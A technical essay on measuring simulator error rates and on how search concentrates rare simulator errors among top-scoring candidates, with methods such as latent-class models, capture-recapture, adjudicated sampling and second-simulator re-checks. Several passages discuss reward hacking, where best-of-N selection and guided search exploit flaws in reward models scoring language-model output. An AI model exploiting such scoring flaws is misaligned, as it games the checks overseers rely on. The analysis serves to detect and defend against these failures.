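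Adding more simulators doesn't remove the need for an assumption. For N programs whose errors may be dependent, Platanios and colleagues count 2ᴺ − N − 1 equations and 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, so there are always N too few equations. They choose the solution with the least dependence between errors, and its estimates were within a few percentage points of the true rates on two data sets. But there is no good reason to prefer that solution for simulators that use the same collision library.

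### When false passes and false fails differ

The three-simulator formula also assumes that a simulator is as likely to pass a bad candidate as to fail a good one. If these rates differ, the formula is wrong even when the errors are independent within each group, good and bad. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises earlier work for confusing independence within each group with independence across all cases.

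Suppose 90 per cent of candidates are good, and each of three simulators fails 1 per cent of the good ones and passes 40 per cent of the bad ones. Each simulator's overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 4.9 per cent. Any two of them are both wrong on 1.6 per cent of cases, nearly seven times the 0.24 per cent given by multiplying their overall rates, because bad candidates are harder for all of them. The formula estimates each error rate as 3.4 per cent, which is too low and does not show that each simulator passes 40 per cent of bad candidates.

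Latent-class models handle this by giving each simulator two error rates. ("Latent" means that nobody observes the true class, good or bad.) If a share π of candidates is good, aᵢ is simulator i's false-pass rate and bᵢ is its false-fail rate, the chance that simulators 1 and 2 both pass a candidate is

π(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) + (1 − π)a₁a₂.

Similar expressions give the chance of every other pattern of verdicts. Three simulators can produce eight patterns, whose frequencies add up to one, so only seven of the frequencies are independent. The model also has seven unknowns: π and two error rates for each simulator.

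A standard way to fit such a model goes back to the statisticians Dawid and Skene. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes a version of it, which for simulators works as follows:

1. Guess the true verdict for each candidate, for example by majority vote.
2. Calculate each simulator's false-pass and false-fail rates as if these guesses were correct.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each candidate is good, giving more weight to simulators with lower error rates.
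4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Two simulators give only three independent numbers for five unknowns. The statisticians Hui and Walter solved this problem for diagnostic tests by using two populations. Their method, explained in *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, requires that the disease be more common in one population than in the other, that each test have the same error rates in both, and that the tests' errors be independent given the animal's true state. The data then give six independent numbers for six unknowns. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* generalizes this to R tests, which need at least R / (2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1) populations, so two tests need two populations and three tests need only one.

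The equivalent for simulators would be two families of scenes with different shares of real failures, such as gentle roads and sharp bends. But sharp bends probably also bring the car closer to the limit set by the requirement, where simulators make more mistakes. The two families would then meet Hui and Walter's first condition, that the shares differ, but break their second, that each simulator has the same error rates in both families.

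Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) studied how dependent errors affect estimates of medical tests' accuracy in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. They generated 504,000 artificial data sets with four tests, two of which gave correlated results for sick patients, and fitted a model that assumed independence. The model typically overestimated the correlated tests' ability to detect the disease by 9 percentage points, and by about 40 in the worst cases. Similarly, two simulators that miss the same failures would look better at catching failures than they are.

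The usual checks of the model's fit detected a problem in 65 to 74 per cent of the data sets, but they identified the correlated pair in only 10 to 12 per cent. In 50 to 65 per cent, they wrongly flagged the two independent tests.

Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) note in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles, that models that allow for different forms of dependence can all fit the same data well and still give different error rates. The verdicts alone therefore can't show which model is right. An engineer who knows which simulators share code has at least some basis for choosing a form of dependence.

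### Counting distinct bugs with capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of bugs in a program, including those that nobody has found.

Suppose one testing campaign finds 30 distinct bugs in a simulator and another finds 24, with 12 in common. The second campaign found 12 of the first campaign's 30 bugs, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the bugs, there must be 24 / 0.4 = 60. In general,

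N = n₁n₂ / n₁₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that the campaigns found and n₁₂ is the overlap. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) calls this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator. The two campaigns found 42 different bugs between them, so the estimate leaves 18 unseen. With an overlap this small, chance alone gives the total a standard error of about eight bugs.

The method assumes that every bug is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. For example, a simulator might have 20 easy bugs and 200 obscure ones, and a campaign might have a 90 per cent chance of finding each easy bug and a 5 per cent chance of finding each obscure one. Two campaigns would each find about 28 bugs, and both would find about 17 of the same bugs, nearly all of them easy. The formula would estimate a total of 47 bugs, when there are actually 220.

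Campaigns that test different scenarios cause the opposite error. If one fuzzer tests bouncing balls and another tests grippers, they will find few bugs in common, and the estimate will be too high. It will also be too high if testers fail to recognise that two discrepancies have the same cause. If they matched only 8 of the 12 shared bugs, the formula would give 90 instead of 60.

Some models relax these assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them by whether they allow some bugs to be easier to find than others, some testers to be better than others, or both. These models need more data. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) says a usable estimate needs at least four inspectors, so two fuzzing campaigns would probably not be enough. None of the models can count a bug that no campaign could detect, such as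 one that two simulators share when the test oracle compares them with each other.

### The chance that the next input finds a new bug

An engineer deciding whether to stop testing may care less about the total number of bugs than about whether the next input is likely to reveal another one. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed an answer from ecology, the Good-Turing estimator:

U = f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of singletons, the species seen exactly once. A species can be any category of behaviour, such as a bug or a path through the program's code. Each input that produced a singleton would have revealed a new species if it had come last, so the share of such inputs is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next input will reveal one. If 10,000 random scenes produce discrepancies with nine distinct causes, four of which appeared only once, the chance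 that the next scene reveals a new cause is about 4 in 10,000.

Böhme demonstrated the method on a fuzzer that tested an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance of a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 8 in ten million. The fuzzer had found no crashes. A crash would have counted as a new species, so these figures were also upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause one.

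A related formula estimates the total number of species, and Böhme's figures show how far off it can be. After 12 hours of fuzzing, it gave an estimate of about 6,370 paths. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408.

Lee and Böhme (2025) describe another weakness of Good-Turing in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*. An input that enters an unexplored part of a program may reach a thousand new blocks of code at once, and Good-Turing counts each block as a separate singleton. In their example, the estimated probability of a discovery jumps to 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Their own estimator instead counts the inputs that contain at least one singleton, which gives 0.03. In tests on eight programs, it had about a fifth of Good-Turing's error. When they checked both methods against bugs in four programs, the new estimator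 was still too high by factors of about 40 to 350, and Good-Turing by factors of about 120 to 3,600. Overestimating is safer than underestimating because it leads to extra testing.

Guided fuzzing can reverse the direction of the error. Good-Turing assumes every input comes from the same distribution, but a guided fuzzer changes its distribution after each discovery. In Lee and Böhme's tests, estimates from Reset, an estimator designed for this problem, were too low by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. An engineer can get a reliable figure by calculating it from a separate batch of purely random inputs.

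These methods count new kinds of discrepancy but ignore their size. Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, tried to predict the largest difference that a fuzzer would find if it kept running. They fitted a curve to the most extreme differences so far, much as hydrologists estimate the height of a hundred-year flood. In a password-checking program, the largest difference in the first 3,226 inputs was 69 instructions. One version of the method predicted a maximum of 73 over the next 20,000 inputs, with a range of 48 to 99, and the true maximum was 96. Over the next 1,000 inputs, it predicted a maximum of 43, which was lower than the maximum already seen, and the true maximum was 84. Another version overestimated the maximum in larger programs by 33 to 207 per cent. Either version would give a rough estimate of how badly two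 simulators might differ.

### When no discrepancy appears

If an engineer runs n random cases in two simulators and finds no discrepancy, the estimated disagreement rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate were d, all n cases would match with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. This probability is 5 per cent when d is about 3/n, which is the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials with more than 30 patients in which none suffers a given side effect.

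After 1,000 matching verdicts, the disagreement rate is therefore probably below 0.3 per cent. By the identity for two simulators, their mean error rate is then below 0.15 per cent plus their joint error rate. Because the joint error rate is unknown, the matching verdicts alone do not limit the mean error rate.

Showing that an error rate is small requires many cases. Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a plan proved safe uses a rate of one in ten thousand. To support that rate, an engineer would need about 30,000 independent checks without an error. A single simulation with 30,000 time steps would not count as 30,000 independent checks, because each step starts from the result of the one before. The cases must also come from the distribution the engineer cares about, since a thousand matching verdicts on empty roads set no limit on the rate of disagreement in heavy traffic.

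### Adjudicating a random sample

The dependable way to learn the joint error rate is to find the right answer for some of the cases. Adjudicators usually check only the discrepancies, because these are the cases where an error is certain. Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis. It treats every agreement as correct, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates.

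*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compared a new test for respiratory infections with an established one and used a third test on the 86 results where they differed. The third test matched the new one in 55 cases and the established one in 31. The paper did not use these results to correct either test's score, because the third test could also be wrong and had been run only on the disagreements.

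To avoid the bias, an engineer can adjudicate random samples of both discrepancies and agreements. Suppose simulators A and B disagree on 800 of 10,000 candidates. The engineer adjudicates 100 of the disagreements and finds A wrong in 30 and B wrong in 70. In a random 200 of the 9,200 agreements, both are wrong in 4, or 2 per cent. The estimated error rates are

A: 0.08 × 0.30 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 4.2%

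B: 0.08 × 0.70 + 0.92 × 0.02 = 7.4%

Using only the discrepancies would have given error rates of 2.4 and 5.6 per cent. Both methods give the same gap between A and B, because joint errors add equally to both rates. Adjudicated discrepancies are therefore enough to show which simulator is more accurate, but not to estimate the error rate of either one.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the agreements. With 4 errors found in 200, the true share could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, and that range alone would put A's error rate between 2.9 and 7 per cent. If the engineer had found no errors in the 200 agreements, then by the rule of three, the true share could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take 3,000 adjudicated agreements. The adjudicator must also be more reliable than the simulators. If it is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, its mistakes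 could account for all four joint errors.

### Using physical tests as the adjudicator

A physical test is usually the most convincing adjudicator and the most expensive. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few physical tests with many simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, simulates every scene, repeats a random subset on a real robot, and estimates the robot's real success rate as

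average simulated score over all scenes + average of (real score − simulated score) over the repeated scenes.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated scenes. An engineer repeats 50 of those scenes on a real robot, which succeeds in 33 of them, compared with 40 in simulation. The correction is (33 − 40)/50, or −14 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 66 per cent.

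This correction measures the simulator's average bias, not its contamination rate. A difference of 7 successes could come from 7 false successes and no false failures, which would be a contamination rate of 14 per cent in the subset, or from 10 false successes and 3 false failures, which would be 26 per cent. Both the bias and the contamination rate can be calculated from the same 50 pairs of runs.

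SureSim's confidence intervals are valid however inaccurate the simulator is, provided that the engineer draws the scenes at random from the conditions of interest and chooses the subset at random. An inaccurate simulator only makes the intervals wider. With SureSim, Badithela and colleagues needed 20 to 25 per cent fewer physical tests in their main experiments, but they also describe a case in which the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

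*Sim2Val* (2025) reports a much larger reduction in the real data needed to test self-driving cars. For one measure, the closest distance to other vehicles at junctions, 138 real scenes with matching simulations gave as narrow an interval as 807 real scenes alone. The reduction was probably larger because the simulator reconstructed scenes that real cars had already recorded. The simulated and real scores correlated at above 0.9. A search that invents new scenes would have no recordings to reconstruct, so the reduction could be much smaller.

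### Correcting for guided inputs

The samples so far were random, but a fuzzer favours some inputs over others. An engineer who knows how strongly it favoured each kind can correct for this by weighting the inputs. If the fuzzer draws input x with probability q(x), and x would occur in use with probability p(x), then x gets the weight w = p(x) / q(x). The estimated error rate is the sum of the weights of the wrong cases divided by the total number of cases.

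For example, suppose containers appear in 5 per cent of a robot's real tasks but in half of a fuzzer's 1,000 scenes. An adjudicator finds errors in 60 of the 500 container scenes and in 5 of the 500 others. The raw error rate is 6.5 per cent. Each container scene has a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 and each other scene has a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, so the corrected rate is

(60 × 0.1 + 5 × 1.9) / 1,000 = 1.55%.

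The same arithmetic works when some cases are more likely to be adjudicated than others. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) proposes checking each case with a known probability, higher where a model's prediction is less certain, then correcting for these probabilities. The example with simulators A and B already applied such a correction. Each adjudicated discrepancy stood for 8 cases and each adjudicated agreement for 46, so A's 30 errors on discrepancies and 4 on agreements represent 240 + 184 = 424 of the 10,000 candidates, or 4.2 per cent.

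Weighting can't correct for kinds of input that the sample leaves out, such as scenes with friction in PHYFU's tests. It also requires the probability of generating each input. Many guided fuzzers don't record this probability, which depends on everything they have found so far.

Very large weights are also a problem. If only 10 of the fuzzer's 1,000 scenes had been tasks without containers, each would have a weight of 95, and a single error among them would add 9.5 percentage points to the estimate. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports that such extreme sampling probabilities, or poor guesses about which cases are uncertain, can make the estimates very noisy. A simple precaution is to draw a fixed share of the inputs at the frequencies expected in use. If that share is 20 per cent, no weight can exceed five.

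## Why rare errors gather among the top-scoring candidates

A contamination rate measured on randomly drawn candidates describes ordinary candidates, but a search returns the candidate with the highest simulated score. An engineer can use a simple model to calculate how often an error too rare to matter on average affects that top-scoring candidate.

### A model with one rare error

Suppose a candidate's simulated score is

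s = v + n + bB,

where v is the true score, n is random noise small enough to stay within the tolerance, and b is the size of a simulator error. B equals 1 for the small share e of candidates that trigger the error (the contaminated ones) and 0 for the rest (the clean ones). Among candidates that score above a threshold t, the contaminated share is

e × P(s > t if contaminated) / [e × P(s > t if contaminated) + (1 − e) × P(s > t if clean)].

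Suppose that scores without errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that one candidate in 10,000 triggers an error that adds 6 to its score. A candidate without the error scores above 4 with probability 0.0000317. A candidate with the error scores above 4 if its score would otherwise have been above −2, which has a probability of 0.977. Among ten million candidates, about 977 with the error and 317 without it would therefore score above 4. The table compares this error with one that is equally common but adds only 0.5.

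| Candidates counted | Contaminated share, error adds 6 | Contaminated share, error adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Score above 2 | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| Score above 3 | 6.9% | 0.05% |
| Score above 4 | 76% | 0.07% |
| Score above 5 | 99.7% | 0.12% |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 removes more than 99 per cent of the remaining clean candidates but only about 14 per cent of the contaminated ones. With the smaller error, both groups shrink at nearly the same rate.

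The sign of the error also matters. If the error subtracted 6, the contamination rate would still be 0.01 per cent, but practically no contaminated candidate would score above 4. An error can also be common among the top scorers but do little damage. If an error added only 0.5 to the scores of a tenth of all candidates, it would contaminate 45 per cent of those above 4.

### How the number of candidates sets the threshold

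The more candidates a search tries, the higher the winning score. For N independent clean candidates, the best score grows roughly as √(2 ln N), which is very slow. With an error that adds 6 to one candidate in 10,000, the results are:

| Candidates searched | Average best clean score | Chance that the winner is contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 62% |
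| 100,000 | 4.4 | over 99.9% |

Searching 100,000 candidates instead of 1,000 improves the best clean score by little more than 1, but makes a contaminated winner almost certain. When the error adds 0.5, the chance of a contaminated winner stays below 0.1 per cent in every row.

In this model the error is unrelated to a candidate's quality, so if a search produces only one contaminated candidate and it wins, it is on average no better than a random candidate. A search of 100,000 candidates would produce about ten contaminated ones and pick the best of them. Without the error, that winner would have scored about 1.5, compared with 4.4 for the best clean candidate.

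*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses the same competition between right and wrong answers from a language model. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal variance, then with enough samples the top-scoring answer comes from the group with the higher mean, however small the gap. But for the error that adds 0.5, the contaminated share would reach one half only at scores above about 18, which would take more than 10⁷⁵ candidates.

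Given enough candidates, the group with the wider spread of scores will produce the top scorer, even if its mean is lower. A bug that usually lowers scores but makes them erratic can therefore still produce the top scorer.

### Why average accuracy says little about the winner

A simulator with the larger error would look excellent in most tests. The error raises the average score by 0.0006, and scores with and without it correlate at 0.998. A random sample of 1,000 candidates would have a 90 per cent chance of containing no contaminated ones. An engineer who measured the contamination rate exactly would find only 0.01 per cent, yet a search of 10,000 candidates would return a contaminated winner more often than not.

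Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general bound. Suppose two scoring systems differ only in how good their top-scoring share δ of candidates really is. The expected true score of the best of N candidates can then differ by at most

(highest possible true score − lowest) × [1 − (1 − δ)ᴺ].

If δ is one in 10,000, the difference is at most 1 per cent of the range for a search of 100 candidates but could be as much as 63 per cent for a search of 10,000. A team that tests its simulator with small searches may therefore notice nothing wrong until it runs a large one.

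Gui and colleagues also tested reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers. In most cases, choosing from more answers did no harm. One exception was a model that scored answers to mathematics problems without seeing the questions. Its share of correct choices was highest when it chose from 4 answers and 6 percentage points lower when it chose from 256.

The clearest real example comes from drug discovery, where chemists use docking programs to rank enormous libraries of molecules by how well each is predicted to fit into a protein. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked 1.3 billion molecules against one protein, the σ2 receptor. More than 98 of the top 100 had hydrogen atoms in the wrong places, which gave them falsely good scores. Beyond the top 100,000, these errors almost disappeared.

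According to Lyu and colleagues, the control screens chemists run beforehand miss these artifacts because the artifacts are so rare. The kind of artifact also changed from protein to protein, so fixing one did not prevent the next. They distinguish these artifacts from ordinary scoring errors, which are common and spread more evenly through the ranking.

One remedy is to take some candidates from lower in the ranking. Lyu and colleagues simulated choosing 100 molecules from five bands of the ranking, from the top 100 down to the top million. For large libraries, this reduced the share of artifacts from 100 per cent to between 25 and 50 per cent. This approach suits drug discovery because hundreds of thousands of molecules may be about equally promising. An engineer who needs one very good plan would give up more by moving down the ranking.

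Larger searches can still be worthwhile. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares a screen of 1.7 billion molecules with an earlier one of 99 million against the same type of protein. The larger screen had twice the hit rate in laboratory tests, so artifacts did not cancel the benefit of searching more widely. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the earlier screen's hit rate comes from only 44 laboratory-tested molecules.

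### The same effect with pass-or-fail verdicts

If a simulator passes every good plan and wrongly passes a share ε of bad ones, and a share α of all plans is good, the false share of passes is

(1 − α)ε / [α + (1 − α)ε].

If the simulator passes 1 per cent of bad plans (ε = 1 per cent) and half of all plans are good, only 1 per cent of passes are false. That share rises to half if one plan in a hundred is good, and to 91 per cent if one in a thousand is good. It rises because good plans are scarcer, while the simulator's accuracy on bad plans stays the same.

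*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies a formula of this kind to answers to mathematics problems, and finds that the share of passes that are false rises with the number of attempts needed to get a pass. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains a similar result by noting that easy tasks pass within a few attempts, which leaves the hard ones, where false passes are more likely. A plan that passes on the ten-thousandth attempt therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the second. If a false pass does enough harm, the best number of attempts can be zero.

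### The optimizer's curse

Selection inflates scores even without a bug. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that if someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is more likely to be too high.

If three options all have a true value of zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. It shrinks when the true values differ, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to the paper's figures gives a disappointment of 0.54 when neighbouring true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The disappointment grows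 with the number of options, reaching about 3.9 with 10,000 equally good ones.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters describe the same effect in robot training in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They train a policy on several versions of a simulator with randomly chosen masses, friction and other settings. The best average score over these versions overstates, in expectation, the best score achievable over all possible settings. An upper bound on the loss from choosing the wrong policy shrinks as the number of versions grows. The analysis assumes that the real world is a draw from the same range of settings, so more versions would not remove a bug that all of them contain.

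Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the mixture model, suppose true scores account for 90 per cent of the variance of clean scores and noise for the other 10 per cent. If there were no bug, the expected true score would be 0.9 times the simulated score, or 3.6 for a candidate that scored 4 and 4.5 for one that scored 5. The adjustment lowers every estimate but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the candidate with the highest score is still the best choice.

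A rare large error also changes the ranking. With the error that adds 6, a candidate that scores 4 is almost certainly clean, because most contaminated candidates score around 6, and its expected true score is 3.4. A candidate that scores 5 has a 94 per cent chance of being contaminated, and its expected true score is −0.6. An engineer who knew e and b could calculate this and choose the candidate with the lower score, but nobody knows the size and frequency of a bug they haven't found.

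### Heavy-tailed errors

An error has a heavy tail if the chance of it exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how such errors affect the results of optimization. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Kwa and colleagues model a score as true value plus error and study the candidates that score above a threshold as that threshold rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score probably comes from a huge error, and the expected true value falls back to that of a random candidate. If the error has a sufficiently light tail, as in a normal distribution, the expected true value keeps rising.

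Both results assume that the error is independent of the true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption in two examples, and in one of them the outcome is worse than random choice.

| Result | Assumptions | Expected true score as selection becomes extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, heavy tail | Error independent of true score, which has a finite mean and a much lighter tail | Returns to the average |
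| Kwa and colleagues, light tail | Error independent of true score, which has no upper limit | Rises without limit |
| Gui and colleagues | Error independent of true score, which has an upper and a lower limit | Normal error: approaches the best possible. Heavy tail: returns to the average |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, normal | True score and error jointly normal, with true scores varying more | Rises without limit |
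| Majka and El-Mhamdi, heavy tail | Large errors tend to occur with low true scores | Falls to the lowest possible |

It is doubtful that a simulator's errors are independent of a candidate's true quality. A plan that slams objects together is probably bad, and violent contact is also where physics engines make large errors. Gui and colleagues prove that if the noise is greatest for the worst candidates, even normally distributed errors can make the top-scoring candidate worse than one chosen at random. In one of their artificial tests, searching further made the result worse even though the scores had a rank accuracy of 83 per cent.

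Kwa and colleagues give another example in which light tails don't help. True values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and only candidates with true values between −1 and 1 have errors, which are normal with a standard deviation of 2. The extreme scores then come from these mediocre candidates. The paper says the expected true value approaches 0 as the score rises, but it should approach 1, because candidates with true values near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given score. With either limit, searching further eventually stops raising the expected true value.

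These theorems describe a limit that a real search may never approach. The mixture model's error is light-tailed and independent of the true score, so by Kwa and colleagues' second result the expected true score must eventually rise without bound, but it first collapses around a score of 5. A contaminated candidate needs a score of 10 to have the same expected true score as a clean candidate with a score of 4. Finding one would take about 300 million candidates, while a clean candidate above 4 turns up about once in 32,000.

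*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of score distributions, including some with heavy tails, the expected score of the best of n candidates grows no faster than a power of log n. Picking the best of n therefore avoids the most severe form of the problem, in which scores grow without bound after only a tiny change in behaviour. But this limit on scores does not guarantee a good winner, since scores in the mixture model grow just as slowly and a search of 100,000 candidates still almost always returns a contaminated one.

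### Whether a search can reach the error

The mixture model treats a search as independent random draws, but most real searches are local. The 100,000 candidates in an evolutionary search, for example, may all descend from a few starting designs. If an error affects only designs very different from these, the search may never find it, and the 99.9 per cent in the earlier table would be far too high.

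Kwa and colleagues' experiments offer some support for this objection. They used a guided search to find text that a reward model would give an extremely high score. After 1,000 rounds, the best score was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for a language model's ordinary output. This was a small gain for text the language model would almost never have written. But they could try only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, and a stronger search might have found higher scores.

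A guided search can also find an error that random sampling would almost never hit. Suppose an exploit needs three specific changes to a design, and each has a one in a hundred chance of appearing in a new candidate. Random sampling would need about a million candidates to get all three at once. If each change raises the score a little, whatever order they come in, a search that keeps improvements needs about 180 candidates on average. But the search does no better than random sampling if the score rises only once all three changes are in place.

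Errors that grow gradually are easier to exploit. Karl Sims's virtual creatures are a likely example, since each slightly faster twitch could earn a slightly higher score. According to the 2021 review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Koos and colleagues suggested in 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on phenomena that the simulator models poorly.

Keeping a search close to a trusted design helps only if the scoring error lies away from that design. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs and an average true score that starts at 0.31. In one version, the scoring errors favour two outputs that are rare at the start. Picking the best of more and more samples first raises the true score to 0.68, then lowers it to 0.10 as the search settles on the rarer of the two. A restricted search, which can change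 the mix of outputs only by a limited amount, cannot concentrate on that output and finishes at 0.60. In the other version, the largest error favours the most common output, and the restricted search finishes at 0.04.

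## Re-checking top candidates in a second simulator

An engineer can catch many exploiting candidates by rescoring a search's top candidates in a second simulator that was not used to select them. A score that depends on an error in the first simulator will usually drop sharply in one that lacks the error. The second simulator only has to run the top candidates, so it can be far slower than the one used for the search.

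### The procedure

1. Freeze the shortlist and write down the rule for accepting a candidate.
2. Translate each candidate and its scene into the second simulator, and test the translation on a candidate already known to work.
3. Run each candidate several times in both simulators, with new random seeds.
4. Compare the drop in score with the drop expected of an honest winner, meaning one whose high score doesn't depend on a simulator error.
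5. Adjudicate the large drops.
6. Accept, reject or abstain.

Freezing the rule stops the engineer from adjusting it later to let a favoured candidate through, but it is easy to freeze it too late. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, withdrew a claim to have fixed one rule in advance because the rule reached version control 2.9 hours after the runs finished.

Running a candidate in a second simulator requires translating more than the scene. *PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes software that runs one humanoid-robot policy in several physics engines. It matches masses, friction, gravity, time step and motor models, converts angles to radians, and rescales the policy's outputs to each engine's joint limits. A mistake in any of these could make a good policy fall over, which would look as if the policy had been exploiting the first simulator. The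 score must also mean the same thing in both engines. *UniLab* (2026) trained policies in two engines with different reward formulas, so it used each policy's original formula when scoring it in the other engine.

Repeated runs help to separate luck from the effect of changing simulators. In *PhySA* (2026), a paper on humanoid locomotion, joint acceleration fell by 59.5 per cent in a single run. It fell by an average of only 7.2 per cent in a three-run replication in the same simulator, and by 2.2 per cent over three runs in another simulator, Isaac. Neither average differs reliably from zero. Someone who compared only the single run with the Isaac runs would probably have attributed the smaller reduction to the change of simulator, but most of the difference had already appeared in the same-simulator replication.

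A large drop in score in the second simulator doesn't show which simulator is wrong, so the engineer rejects a candidate only after an analysis or a physical test traces its high score to an error in the first simulator. If nobody can find the cause with reasonable effort, the engineer neither uses the candidate nor records it as bad, and either waits for a physical test or tries the next candidate.

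### How far an honest winner should fall

Clean winners also lose some of their score in the re-check, because of the optimizer's curse. In the earlier model of a rare error, noise made up 10 per cent of the variance of clean scores. If the second simulator has new noise of the same size, a clean candidate that scored 4 in the search will average 3.6 in the re-check, with a standard deviation of 0.44. Its score will drop by more than 1.3 only about 2 per cent of the time. If a candidate scored 4 because of an error worth 6 points, its score will drop by 5.8 on average, so rejecting candidates whose scores drop by more than 2 or 3 would separate the two groups almost perfectly. If the error added only 0.5, the average drop would be 0.85, which is too close to the clean candidate's average drop of 0.4 to tell them apart.

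Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, brought a related quantity into robot learning under the name simulation optimization bias. If J(θ) is policy θ's average score over all possible copies of a simulator with randomly varied settings, and J* is the highest average that any policy could reach, the bias is

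G(θ) = J* − J(θ).

Nobody knows J*, but it can't exceed the expected best score in a search over n random copies, because that score is optimistic. (Hobbs and Hepenstal had proved a similar optimism for linear programs in 1989.) This gives an upper bound:

G(θ) ≤ E[best average score over n copies] − J(θ).

If θ won such a search, the right-hand side is the expected drop in its score when an engineer re-scores it in new copies. Muratore and colleagues' algorithm, SPOTA, estimates the bound by training rival policies on new batches of copies and measuring how much they outscore the candidate on those batches. It stops when the upper confidence limit on the gap is small enough, and otherwise starts again with more copies.

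This estimate covers variations of one engine but not a switch to another. Muratore and colleagues trained policies to balance a ball on a plate in the Vortex engine and tested them in Bullet, after matching the two engines as closely as they could. The learned policies did worse in Bullet, though training on varied copies of the simulation reduced the drop in performance. A controller calculated from the equations of motion did well in both engines. SPOTA's guarantee doesn't carry over to the second engine, partly because the two process friction coefficients differently.

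An engineer therefore has to measure how much scores usually drop between the two simulators, and can do this by running ordinary, unselected candidates in both. But a winner that doesn't exploit the first simulator could still lose more than an ordinary candidate, because the search has tuned it to that simulator's physics. Earlier winners that adjudication has cleared are therefore a better comparison.

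### What a pass is worth

Let c be the contaminated share of the shortlist, q the chance that an exploiting candidate passes the re-check, and s the chance that a clean one does. A share cq of the shortlist is contaminated and passes, and a share (1 − c)s is clean and passes. The contaminated share of the passes is therefore

cq / [cq + (1 − c)s].

In the rare-error model, a search of ten million candidates left 977 contaminated and 317 clean candidates with scores above 4, so 76 per cent were contaminated. If clean candidates pass the second simulator at a rate of s = 0.9, about 285 of them pass. If contaminated candidates pass at a rate of q = 0.02, about 20 of them pass, and they make up 6 per cent of all passes. If q is 0.3, about 293 contaminated candidates pass, and they make up 51 per cent.

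The same second simulator is worth less on a more extreme shortlist:

| Shortlist | Contaminated before the re-check | After a pass, q = 0.02 | After a pass, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 3 | 6.9% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Scores above 4 | 76% | 6% | 51% |
| Scores above 5 | 99.7% | 87% | 99% |

Above 5, the search leaves only about three clean candidates among more than 800 contaminated ones, so even if only 2 per cent of the contaminated candidates pass, they outnumber the clean ones. A stricter second simulator helps only if it lowers the ratio of q to s. If it passed only 10 per cent of clean candidates and q stayed at 0.02, 38 per cent of the passes above 4 would be contaminated.

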